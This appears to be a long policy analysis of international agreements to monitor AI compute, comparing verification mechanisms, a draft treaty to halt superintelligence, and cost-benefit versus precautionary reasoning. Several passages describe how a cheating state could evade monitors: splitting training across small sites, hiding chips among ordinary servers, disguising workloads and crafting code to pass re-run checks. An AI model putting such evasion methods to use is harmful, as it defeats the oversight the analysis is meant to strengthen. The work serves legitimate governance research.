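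## Assessing an international monitoring agreement

A government can search, fine or prosecute a company that breaks a monitoring rule, but it cannot do that to another government. A treaty on AI compute therefore has to work even when one member is trying to deceive the rest. Scher and Thiergart assume that a cheating state would spend billions of dollars on a secret AI project, and perhaps billions more on hiding it.

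Let G be what a government expects to gain from cheating if nobody finds out, and L what it would lose if somebody did. Cheating does not pay if

chance of discovery > G / (G + L)

Suppose a secret project would bring a country $200 billion if it stayed hidden, and discovery would cost the country $300 billion in sanctions and lost trade. A 40 per cent chance of discovery is then enough to deter it. If the project would bring $2 trillion and the penalty were the same, the chance would have to be about 87 per cent.

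G depends on what the government believes about AI. A government convinced that advanced AI would kill its own people would gain nothing by building it secretly. Scher and Thiergart point out that a government that thinks the risk is fairly low has a reason to race ahead, because it would keep most of the benefits while the whole world shared the risk. An agreement therefore needs the most monitoring when its members disagree about the danger, which is also when they are least likely to want to pay for it.

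Inspection also exposes secrets to a rival. A domestic regulator who reads a company's training code has little use for it, but a foreign inspector may work for a government that would like to copy it. Each member of the agreement also gives up some of its own AI projects, while the reduction in risk benefits other countries too, including those that never joined. A government that counts only its own costs and benefits can therefore reject an agreement that would be good for the world.

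### How much compute to watch

Scher and Thiergart write that monitors might need to watch only the world's 50 largest data centres if things go well. They think monitors will more likely have to watch much more compute, especially as time passes.

How much must be monitored depends first on which activity is dangerous. If a dangerous model is already available to download, monitors have to worry about inference as well as training, and a small model can run on a laptop. Cheaper hardware also increases how much they have to monitor, since a dollar buys about 1.3 times as many operations each year, on top of the gains from better algorithms. If only the most capable models of the day are dangerous, however, monitors can concentrate on whoever has the most compute.

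Distributed training could matter more than any of these. A training run that needs 100,000 H100s could be split across 20 sites with 5,000 each. A determined state could afford this even if it cost 30 per cent more. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. By one estimate, about 500 data centres already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so a state could hide its chips among ordinary servers.

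For this reason Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips. Data centres are harder to check because more than 80 per cent of their power went to work other than AI in 2024, so most visits would find no AI chips. The plan's weakness is that nobody has centrally tracked the chips already sold.

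### When the risk does not outweigh the cost

Scher and Thiergart accept that monitoring more compute costs more, and that it could invade privacy or expose military sites. But they expect the risk from dangerous AI to be "an overwhelming consideration in most cases", though they give no figures to support this. Their claim is easy to believe for the 50 largest data centres but doubtful as a general rule, because it compares the whole risk with the cost of monitoring, whereas officials choosing what to cover need to know what each further extension of monitoring would add.

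Suppose unmonitored AI causes an expected loss of $10 billion a year. Monitoring 50 sites costs $100 million a year and prevents $6 billion of that loss. Monitoring another 5,000 costs $1.5 billion and prevents $1 billion more. The original $10 billion risk is far larger than the $1.6 billion total cost of monitoring, but the extension costs $500 million a year more than it saves. That gap would be wider if the extension reached home computers.

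The claim also fails if members would never punish a powerful cheater, because monitoring would then remove little of the risk, however large the risk is.

Monitoring can also create risks of the same kind. Suppose an agreement lowers the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, a benefit worth $10 billion a year. If inspections make a dangerous model easier to steal and so raise that chance by 0.05 points, half the benefit is lost. A false accusation that led to a military strike could eliminate the rest. Assuming a larger disaster does not strengthen the case for monitoring here, because it increases both the benefit and the expected harm.

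Finally, some people think the risk is tiny. If the yearly chance of a $100 trillion loss is one in a million, the expected loss is $100 million a year, which would not justify a monitoring system that cost $1 billion a year.

### Comparing the mechanisms

Scher and Thiergart rate mechanisms by feasibility and by how long they would take to design and put in place, but not by price. A high feasibility rating means they know of no major technical obstacle. A medium rating means fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year. They assume governments act with the urgency the United States showed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they have low confidence in most of the ratings. The table's last column is a judgement about where most of the expense would fall.

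| Mechanism | What the other side learns | Feasibility and time needed | Likely main expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns which chips, and where | High, under 1 year | Operators' paperwork |
| Joint checks at data-centre entrances | Whether chips enter or leave | High, under 2 years | Inspectors' pay and travel |
| Power and network sensors | Patterns of activity, but little of its content | High, 1 to 3 years | Devices for millions of chips |
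| Re-running recorded work | Code, data and models, unless a secure site protects them | Medium, 1 to 5 years | A data centre both sides trust |
| Secure device beside each chip | Whatever the device reports | Medium, 2 to 5 years | Design, then a device for every chip |

The registry and the entrance checks are the most ready and probably the cheapest, but they show only where chips are. Sensors are easy to build, but their readings are hard to interpret. Scher and Thiergart think a state could disguise training by running it less efficiently, which would add perhaps 20 per cent to the cost.

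*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) also rates tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centres as highly ready. But it gives its lowest rating to secure hardware that limits or reports a chip's use, meaning that such hardware has no working prototype. Its scale differs from the table's, but Scher worked on both, so a medium rating in the table offers little reassurance.

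*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms into four levels, from deployable now to speculative. Billing records and coarse power monitoring are in the first level. But power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often they would raise false alarms. Software that classifies cloud workloads has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to fool it.

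Counters built into the chip would be more informative, and the hardware might be cheap. One design adds 10,000 small security blocks that together take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. The bigger drawback is delay. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years before enough chips have the feature. Even if work started in January 2027, an agreement would have to rely on inspectors until at least mid-2032. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms most important to a treaty are the least mature.

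This is a reason to fund the research before anyone has agreed to a treaty. Suppose the research costs $500 million, there is a 10 per cent chance of a treaty, and having the devices ready would then save $20 billion in inspections and needlessly idle chips. The research would be worth an expected $2 billion. Ansari would also accept devices that show when somebody has tampered with them, which should be easier to make than tamper-proof ones.

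*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in chips, taps on the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A complete version of any layer could verify compliance on its own. The human layers are closest to ready, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

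A cheater looks for the weakest point in the monitoring. Baker and colleagues explain that monitors have to check that reports are accurate, that the reported work follows the rules, that known clusters do no unreported work, and that no clusters are hidden. If monitors would catch 95 per cent of false reports but only 30 per cent of hidden clusters, a cheater would hide a cluster. Spending more to catch 99 per cent of false reports would add almost nothing to the chance of catching that cheater.

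Several layers aimed at the same weak point help. If three independent layers each have a 50 per cent chance of finding a hidden cluster, the chance that at least one finds it is 87.5 per cent. Real layers would not be fully independent, so their combined chance would be lower. For example, a state that can frighten whistleblowers can probably also coach the staff whom inspectors interview.

Re-running recorded work requires keeping the records. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data would add on the order of 0.01 per cent to the cost of running a model. The prices they use, $90 for two terabytes of storage and $2 an hour for an H100, give about 0.02 per cent for a month's storage. The difference hardly matters, because if companies spent $100 billion a year on inference, storage would cost $10 million to $20 million. Confidentiality is a bigger problem, because the records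 could include medical data or state secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the records for perhaps only days and exempting customers with small amounts of data.

Monitors would not have to re-run everything. If a share f of the recorded pieces of work is false and monitors check n of them at random,

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 per cent of the pieces are false, 300 checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, whether the data centre recorded a hundred thousand pieces or a hundred million. This assumes that a false piece always fails its check, but a state could design code or data to pass, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

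### A draft agreement to prevent superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett and Scher work, has published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The table shows its main limits. The rental costs are based on $2 an hour for an H100 and the draft's assumed training efficiency.

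| Activity | Cost of the compute | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Training with up to 10^22 FLOP | Up to $5,600 to rent | No approval needed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | $5,600 to $560,000 to rent | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site |
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Over $560,000 to rent | Ban |
| Post-training with more than 10^23 FLOP | Over $56,000 to rent | Ban |
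| Owning a cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Over about $500,000 to buy | Monitored sites only |

Officials could make exceptions for work they consider safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. People could keep using existing models.

These limits are strict even for a treaty proposal. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals that would start regulating at thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. One of them sets its outright ban at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 25 times the draft's.

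The cluster limit would cover few individuals but many universities, hospitals and small companies, since three standard eight-chip servers in one building exceed it. Large data centres could stay in place under monitoring. Owners of smaller clusters over the limit would generally have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely.

Most AI chips are in a small number of large sites, so monitors could cover most of the compute quickly. The plan is to register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest clusters would take up to two years, although the treaty text requires a full register within 120 days. Scher and colleagues concede that clusters below 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

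The draft sets the limit this low so that illegal training would take longer. By its figures, 16 H100s need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, while 100 need 117 days. A limit of 100 chips would let monitors skip the hardest part of the search, but a cheater could then break the training ban in about four months with a cluster too small to require registration. Whether the lower limit justifies the harder search depends on how dangerous a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be. Scher and colleagues expect such models to be safe with current algorithms and chose the limit partly as a buffer. They call their numbers guesses.

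The six-layer study offers little support for a limit this low, because Baker and colleagues consider only work that occupies thousands of chips for months. They warn that checking smaller work would be more intrusive and require more precise methods.

Approving small training runs would also be expensive relative to their size. If two inspectors each spent two days on a review at $1,000 a day, the review would cost $4,000. That would add about 70 per cent to the compute cost of a run at 10^22 FLOP, but less than 1 per cent at 10^24. The inspectors would read the training code, so a Chinese official could learn an American company's methods, or an American official a Chinese company's. Approving common kinds of small runs in advance would avoid much of the cost of reviews.

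### What the agreement would cost

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks of their draft agreement but don't estimate their total size. The world would forgo some useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would lose money. Nobody could train successors to the 50 to 100 models that developers had trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would otherwise make the compute limits useless within a few years. The research restrictions would directly affect thousands or tens of thousands of researchers.

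Members could also use force, as a last resort, against a country that tried to build superintelligence, and an analyst should include the expected cost of a resulting war. A 1 per cent yearly chance of a war that cost $1 trillion would add $10 billion a year, which may well be more than the inspectors would cost.

Scher and colleagues justify the agreement by the size of the danger, and consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable. A break-even calculation shows how much their argument depends on that estimate. If the halt costs the world $1 trillion a year, including lost growth, and each of 8 billion lives is valued at $1 million (a tenth of the American figure, because most people are poorer), the agreement has to lower the yearly chance of extinction by 1 in 8,000 to break even. For someone who expects a 10 per cent chance spread over 20 years, or about 1 in 200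 a year, the agreement would only have to remove a fortieth of the risk. For someone who puts the yearly chance at 1 in 10,000, the agreement would cost more than it was worth even if it removed the risk entirely.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic takes the risk seriously but rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable. Scholefield and colleagues prefer a treaty under which auditors examine models above a threshold and can pause development if the risk is unacceptable. This would preserve many more of the benefits than a full stop, but it depends on tests of a model's dangers. Scholefield and colleagues accept that such tests cannot yet show that a model is safe.

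Another objection is that a body that tracks chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, since superintelligence might give between one and ten people unrivalled power. This reply is persuasive if, without an agreement, a company would soon build a controllable superintelligence, but much less so if nobody would for decades.

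The draft also assumes that no existing model is dangerous to run. If one is, monitors must control inference as well as training, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more invasive. Developers have trained much more capable models since November 2025, when the draft came out, so a government should check this assumption before adopting the rest of the draft.

If a halt costs anything like $1 trillion a year, monitoring is a small part of the total, and better monitoring could pay for itself by letting more harmless work continue. Devices that cost $5 billion a year but preserved 1 per cent of the lost output would save $10 billion. By contrast, rival states could easily verify a moratorium on making AI chips, which Barnett and colleagues also consider, but everyone would lose whatever the new chips could safely have done.

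### Nuclear safeguards as a yardstick

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. According to Scher and colleagues, it monitors more than 700 declared facilities. Its regular budget for verification was roughly €150 million a year in the early 2020s, or a little over €200,000 per facility. At the same rate, monitoring 50 data centres would cost about €11 million a year and monitoring 5,000 would cost about €1.1 billion. Even the larger sum is small compared with the harm the agreement is supposed to prevent.

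Inspecting a data centre would probably cost more than inspecting a nuclear site. Inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the result with the records, but counting chips does not reveal what they are doing, because the same chip can run a permitted chatbot or train a forbidden model. The draft agreement also needs inspectors on site to approve individual training runs, whereas nuclear inspectors can often make periodic visits.

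The amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes slowly, whereas the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall every year, so the number of sites to inspect could keep growing. The politics also differ, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five nuclear powers it recognises to open their weapons programmes to the IAEA, but inspectors under an AI agreement would have to start with the two leading powers. A closer precedent is the START treaty, which Washington and Moscow signed in 1991 to limit their nuclear weapons. After it took effect in 1994, the United States and Russia inspected each other's weapons sites.

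Imperfect safeguards can also be useful. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb, but most observers still think the treaty has kept the number of nuclear states down. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence built anywhere could be fatal. If they are right, an agreement as effective as nuclear safeguards would mainly delay superintelligence, and an analyst should value it by the length of the delay and what people do in that time.

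### Who would pay

All IAEA members contribute to its regular budget, broadly according to their means. The draft would instead charge only the members of its Executive Council, initially the United States and China. Suppose monitoring costs $6 billion a year and prevents an expected $10 billion of harm worldwide, a quarter of it in the United States and a fifth in China. The figures below are in billions of dollars a year.

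| | Harm prevented | Net benefit if the two powers split the cost | Net benefit if everyone pays in proportion to benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| China | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.8 |
| Everyone else | 5.5 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| World | 10.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The world gains $4 billion however the cost is shared, but under the draft's rule both founders would be better off staying out. Sharing the cost more widely makes the agreement worthwhile for everyone. It would also give the other members grounds to ask for a say in how the agreement is run, whereas the draft reserves vetoes for the Executive Council. The founders may decide that control is worth an extra $3.3 billion a year between them.

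Monitoring is also only part of what an agreement would cost each country. The United States would lose the most AI business, so it would bear a larger share of the total cost even if the countries split the inspectors' wages equally. Other members could compensate it, or it could accept the loss in return for more security. If the two powers believed the danger was anywhere near as large as Scher and colleagues do, either would gain by paying the whole $6 billion, and dividing the bill would be a minor part of the negotiation.

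## Whether cost-benefit should be the main criterion

Officials could decide what to monitor or permit without weighing costs against benefits. They could act against any threat of catastrophe, set a limit on acceptable risk, pursue a fixed goal at the lowest cost, or refuse to violate certain rights. Barnett and Scher ask whether cost-benefit analysis should be the primary method, and the answer depends on how it compares with these alternatives.

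Suppose a government has three ways to treat a new kind of AI. The figures in this example are invented, and benefits and chances are yearly. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and a catastrophe would cost 10,000.

| Option | Benefit | Chance of catastrophe | Expected value | Expected value if every chance triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 1% | 0 | −200 |
| Monitor | 99 | 0.5% | 49 | −51 |
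| Prohibit | 20 | 0.1% | 10 | −10 |

Expected value is the benefit minus 10,000 times the chance. Prohibition leaves some benefit because people keep using older AI, and some risk because somebody may break the ban. On cost-benefit grounds, the government should monitor the AI if the estimates are right and prohibit it if the risks are three times as high as estimated.

If the three risks rise and fall together, monitoring is the best option whenever they are between a fiftieth of the estimates and almost twice the estimates. Officials who cannot say whether the risk of doing nothing is 0.05 or 1.5 per cent should therefore monitor either way. Monitoring also beats both alternatives even if it removes much less than half the risk, as long as it removes more than about a ninth.

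### What the method does well

Officials who look only at the dangers of AI can overlook the people it would have helped. In *Regulating AI*, Harvard economist Furman (2025) wants regulators to count the harm from delaying AI too, such as cancer deaths when a drug arrives late and crashes that self-driving cars would have avoided. The people harmed this way rarely lobby, because a patient who dies waiting for a drug does not know which rule delayed it. Furman also wants officials to compare AI with the humans who now do the job, not with perfection.

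The cost of slowing AI is also uncertain. Furman cites forecasts that AI will add 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year to productivity growth. In an American economy of about $29 trillion, one year's gain would be $29 billion to $290 billion.

Furman writes that, "almost by definition", regulation would produce more net benefits under cost-benefit analysis than under a precautionary approach. That is true only if the estimates are good. If the risks in the invented case are three times the estimates, officials who trust the analysis will monitor the AI and lose 51, while officials who prohibit it as a precaution will lose 10. Furman also overstates Europe's caution by describing it as delaying AI until it is proven absolutely safe. The EU's AI Act lets companies sell high-risk products that meet its requirements.

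Publishing a comparison of costs and benefits makes it harder for an interest group to present its own advantage as the public's. Furman warns that big companies may welcome rules that keep out competitors, as medieval guilds did. An analyst can count the lost competition as a cost. Companies that oppose a rule also have to say how much it would cost them and why.

The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* (2026) argues that experience has increasingly shown critics were wrong to expect cost-benefit analysis to weaken health and safety rules. It also argues that courts make well-analysed rules harder to undo. The AI Diffusion Rule, which had no published estimate of its benefits, was easy to drop. Cost-benefit analysis can also support action when disaster is not certain, since Jones's model justified heavy spending against a 1 per cent risk.

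Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, gives a reason why even a government that cares mainly about catastrophes should compare costs and benefits. Suppose it faces ten hazards that might be catastrophic, with unknown probabilities, and ten others that would be extremely bad and are quite likely. If it spends whatever it takes to remove one potential catastrophe, it may have nothing left to prevent a disaster with a 90 per cent chance of happening.

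American agencies have rarely applied cost-benefit analysis to catastrophic risks. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, attributes this more to procedure than to the method itself. That is consistent with AI regulation, where many rules escape analysis through exemptions and late amendments. But better procedure would not supply the missing probabilities of catastrophe.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

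People face Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, when they can list the possible outcomes but cannot say how likely each one is. Sunstein sees no basis for saying whether the chance of AI doing horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent. According to *Dark Speculation* (2025), nobody can even list all the relevant events for the most advanced AI. The paper proposes inventing disaster scenarios systematically, which would lengthen the list but could not show that it was complete.

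Phillips-Robins (2022) replies in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* that officials cannot avoid probabilities, because they have to choose and every choice implies some. A government that monitors in the invented case is acting as if the risks are less than twice the estimates, whether or not it writes that down. People whose implied probabilities are inconsistent can also accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, which philosophers call a Dutch book. For example, somebody who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a disaster happens, and 60 cents for another worth $1 if it doesn't, loses 20 cents either way.

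Sunstein accepts that choices imply probabilities but denies that anyone should rely on them, since even his two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers imply probabilities. He is right that these implied probabilities are not evidence, but officials still have to choose, as Phillips-Robins says. A sensible analyst would therefore report the range of risks over which each option is best, and ask whether anyone has grounds for believing that the true risk lies outside that range.

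Officials may be able to decide knowing only a range for the risk. If the risk of doing nothing is somewhere between 0.1 and 1.5 per cent, monitoring is the best option throughout that range, so they don't need to know how likely each value is. If the range extends to 3 per cent, the analysis does not settle the choice. One old suggestion is to treat all outcomes as equally likely when nothing is known about them, which Sunstein calls essentially arbitrary. An official who lists two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe, would give catastrophe a chance of one half, while another who divides "no catastrophe" into large, small and zero benefits would give catastrophe a chance of one quarter.

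Officials can sometimes decide by comparing the best and worst outcomes, without estimating probabilities. In one of Sunstein's examples, a technology would bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst, so banning it makes little sense unless the $10 million matters a great deal. This method works when one side of the comparison is small, so it doesn't help much with AI that might cure most diseases or kill everyone.

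Recommending that policymakers ignore an uncertain risk implies confidence that the risk is small. An article in Lawfare reports that several prominent people in the AI debate want policymakers to ignore catastrophic risks because they are so uncertain. In the invented case, doing nothing is best only if its risk is below 0.02 per cent, so anyone who recommends it is confidently claiming that the risk is that low.

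The International Center for Law & Economics has a better argument for waiting. It would regulate only when the benefits exceed the costs, and thinks that regulating early means losing the chance to learn from experience. Its model is a 2004 American law that barred most rules to protect space tourists until 2023 unless there was a serious accident. The industry grew, and regulators now have flight data to base standards on. But the passengers had to give informed consent, and the government kept its safety standards for the general public. Most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm will not have agreed to the risk. Waiting also preserves the choice to regulate later only if the harm is reversible.

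### Losses that may have no limit

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, raises a more technical objection, which he calls the dismal theorem. Under certain assumptions, the expected loss from a catastrophe is infinite, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis cannot be completed.

The sum has a limit only if disasters become less likely fast enough as they become larger. The table below uses invented numbers to compare a thin tail, in which a disaster ten times as large is a hundredth as likely, with a fat tail, in which it is a fifth as likely.

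| Size of disaster | Chance, thin tail | Expected loss | Chance, fat tail | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 1% | $10 billion | 1% | $10 billion |
| $10 trillion | 0.01% | $1 billion | 0.2% | $20 billion |
| $100 trillion | 0.0001% | $0.1 billion | 0.04% | $40 billion |
| $1,000 trillion | 0.000001% | $0.01 billion | 0.008% | $80 billion |

The total approaches $11.1 billion with the thin tail, and an analyst can ignore the largest disasters. With the fat tail, each row adds twice as much as the one above, so the total depends on where the analyst stops adding rows.

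Weitzman argues that fat tails arise naturally from ignorance. Analysts have to estimate how variable the future is from limited data, and the chance that they have underestimated it makes extreme outcomes more likely than they would be if the variability were known. People also value an extra dollar more as they get poorer. In Weitzman's model, as disasters get worse, the value of an extra dollar rises faster than the probability of those disasters falls, so people would give up an unlimited amount of what they have now to be sure of having a little more later.

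An analyst can remove the infinity by assuming that consumption cannot fall below some floor. Weitzman derives the floor from a number, λ, that resembles the value of a statistical life but applies to civilisation as a whole. With γ, the measure of how fast extra income loses its value, set at 2,

lowest possible consumption = today's consumption ÷ (1 + λ)

If λ is 100, the floor on consumption is about 1 per cent of today's level, and an extra dollar at that floor is worth about 10,000 times what it is worth now. If λ is 1,000, the floor is 0.1 per cent and an extra dollar is worth about a million times as much. The result is finite, but it depends on the value of λ, which nobody knows.

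Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, answers that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. A fat tail is not enough. In Nordhaus's simplified version, where a larger k means a thinner tail, the expected value of an extra dollar stays finite if

γ < k + 1

Nordhaus estimated k from large falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. His estimates ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5. Even at the lowest estimate, the theorem holds only if γ is at least 3.3, and Weitzman uses 2.

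The theorem also assumes that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus points out that if this were true, the world would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance of a collision. The theorem does not compare policies either. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, they would make expected losses enormous but have no effect on which policy was best. Similarly, if a government cannot change the risk from a foreign project, that risk is the same under all its options and does not affect which one is best.

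Nordhaus still concludes that analysts must pay careful attention to extreme events, and lists "robotic enslavement" among the exotic ones. His evidence is also less reassuring for AI than for climate change. Ice cores give an upper limit on how much the climate warms when carbon dioxide doubles, but AI has no such record, and past wars and depressions may be a poor guide to the losses AI could cause.

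Weitzman's more modest point, that the result can depend on an arbitrary limit to the loss, therefore still holds. In the invented case, a catastrophe costs $10 trillion. If it cost more than about $19.8 trillion, prohibition would be better than monitoring. The death of every American would cost $3.4 quadrillion at the usual value of a statistical life, which would make prohibition much better than monitoring.

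Very large losses are a problem for cost-benefit analysis even when they are finite, because a tiny chance of preventing one can outweigh a near-certain chance of saving thousands of lives. Phillips-Robins gives the example of particle accelerators, which some scientists thought had a minute chance of destroying the Earth. An analyst who accepted every such suggestion would ban a lot of physics research. Phillips-Robins thinks that the more a programme claims to achieve, the more officials should doubt the claim, and that any policy resting on tiny probabilities also needs a plausible argument in words. This check is sensible, but it means that part of the decision depends on the judgment of whoever assesses the argument, not on the calculation.

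### Guesses, and who makes them

Agencies often propose a rule without quantifying its main benefit, as the Bureau of Industry and Security did with the cloud customer rule. Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner's *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* (2016) asks how an agency can then know that a rule does more good than harm, and argues that agencies should put numbers on benefits even when the evidence is poor. John Coates's *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation* (2015), however, examines six financial rules and argues that precise and reliable figures were not feasible, and that numbers based on guesswork can disguise officials' judgment instead of constraining it.

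Masur and Posner have the better argument about ordinary hacking, because an agency can correct a poor guess after a few years of incidents. Coates's warning is more serious for a single catastrophe, because the agency cannot correct its guess that way. But a published guess at least lets readers substitute their own, which they cannot do if the agency says only that the benefits are "substantial".

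Companies and officials can also manipulate risk estimates. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) warns that a company can exploit the subjectivity of these estimates to get the result it wants. It suggests that regulators check the estimates, bring in outside assessors, and have different assessors estimate different steps leading to a disaster. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much AI helps an attacker form the idea, another how much it helps them acquire the pathogen, and another how much it helps them release it, which would make it harder for any one assessor to steer the final number.

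This objection applies to any criterion that uses estimates. It may apply more strongly to a risk limit than to cost-benefit analysis, because a company just above the limit gains a great deal by slightly lowering its estimate. In the invented case, after the risks had tripled, someone would have to understate them by about a third to change the choice from prohibition to monitoring.

### Who bears the risk, and what is not for sale

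A cost-benefit analysis normally adds up gains and losses regardless of who gains or loses. Kolt (2024) points out that organisations building AI are unlikely to bear the full social cost of the harm their AI causes. If a model earns its developer and customers $100 billion and imposes an expected loss of $60 billion on everyone else, the total is positive, though most people are worse off. The winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but nothing requires them to, and they cannot compensate people who have died.

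Officials can deal with part of this inside the analysis by reporting gains and losses separately for each group, giving more weight to losses among the poor, or making developers pay for some of the expected harm. Furman would leave lost jobs and inequality to training, wage subsidies and taxes, which is reasonable for losses that money can compensate for. For deaths, a limit on the risk to each person is more direct. Koessler and colleagues note that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

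An analyst can estimate what people would pay to avoid surveillance, but if privacy is a right, a government may not violate it just because others gain more than the people being watched lose. Suppose that reading users' messages would lower the risk under monitoring from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent, raising the expected value from $49 billion to $59 billion. On cost-benefit grounds, the government should read the messages unless it values the lost privacy at more than $10 billion, but a binding right to privacy would forbid this however large the gain.

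The calculation is still useful because it shows that respecting the right costs $10 billion a year, which voters may think is well worth paying. Most monitoring of compute would conflict less sharply with individual rights. A register of large clusters exposes commercial information about companies, whose claim to secrecy is much weaker than a person's claim to private correspondence. Identity checks on cloud customers are harder to classify, since a dissident may depend on being anonymous.

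### Precaution and maximin

The precautionary principle has many versions, but most of them tell governments to act against an extreme threat even when they cannot establish its probability. Its most exact form is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the invented case, the worst outcomes are:

| Option | Benefit minus the cost of a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | −9,900 |
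| Monitor | −9,901 |
| Prohibit | −9,980 |

A government that followed maximin strictly would therefore do nothing, whether the risks were as estimated or three times as high. Because a catastrophe is possible under all three options, they differ under maximin only in the benefits they give up, however much monitoring or prohibition reduces the chance of catastrophe. If a catastrophe also wiped out the year's benefits, the three options would tie. Phillips-Robins makes this point about pandemics, where no available policy removes the worst case and maximin gives no guidance.

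If prohibition did remove all the risk, maximin would favour it however small the risk was. For example, maximin would keep Phillips-Robins's hypothetical heart drug off the market because it has a 0.001 per cent chance of harming millions, even though it would probably save thousands of lives.

Under a looser form of precaution, officials would make the chance of catastrophe as low as they can. They would then prohibit the AI in both versions of the hypothetical case, whatever the lost benefits. This only works if prohibiting the AI carries no risk of catastrophe. An AI that might cause a catastrophe might also prevent one, for example by finding a treatment for a new disease, so precaution doesn't settle which danger to avoid.

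The philosopher John Rawls, whose work inspired many defences of maximin, recommended it only when people have no reliable probabilities, care very little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and face outcomes they could hardly accept. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threat must be realistic. AI plausibly meets the conditions about unknown probabilities and unacceptable outcomes, but whether it meets the condition about gains is disputed. Giving up 80 of the 100 in the invented case is not a small sacrifice, though someone who thinks existing AI already provides most of what people need might accept losing the further gains.

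Gardiner's examples, which Sunstein discusses, were climate change and genetically modified crops. The crops now look like a poor example, which is a reason to be careful about applying the principle to a new technology before anyone knows much about it.

Sunstein nevertheless defends maximin against the standard complaint that only someone with an infinite dislike of risk would follow it. The complaint assumes that people know the probabilities, and under Knightian uncertainty they don't. He thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than another's, the two options offer similar gains, and avoiding the worst case costs little. Although he is a prominent defender of cost-benefit analysis, he thinks that when a threat is catastrophic, its probability is unknown, and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, strong protective measures are reasonable even if they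 turn out to be excessive.

Precaution need not exclude cost-benefit analysis. Kaivanto (2025) argues in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* that weak forms of the two principles are compatible. Cost-benefit analysis conflicts seriously with versions that ignore either the probability of harm or the value of what a rule prevents.

### Limits on acceptable risk

A risk limit combines a probability with a severity of harm. Under American aviation rules, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues argue that such limits would focus AI companies on harm to society. Committing to a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide later that whatever risk it finds is acceptable.

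Many regulators limit each person's risk of death to one in a million a year. If the catastrophe in the invented case would kill one person in 1,000, that limit allows a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe a year. At the estimated risks, only prohibition meets the limit. If the risks triple, even prohibition has a risk of 0.3 per cent, and officials would have to reject all three options. They would then need another rule for choosing, because one of the three will happen anyway.

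The choice of risk limit is hard to defend. Regulators can base it on the risks people accept in daily life, copy another industry's limit or carry out a cost-benefit analysis, and Koessler and colleagues find that most have copied another industry. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a British standard for transporting dangerous goods allows a yearly chance of one in a million, while a Swiss standard for fixed installations and tunnels allows one in 100 billion. The difference in activities hardly explains a 100,000-fold gap. Because AI's benefits may not resemble those of any other industry, Koessler and colleagues think a systematic cost-benefit analysis may be necessary to set its limit. Regulators who use a risk limit may therefore still have to compare costs and benefits.

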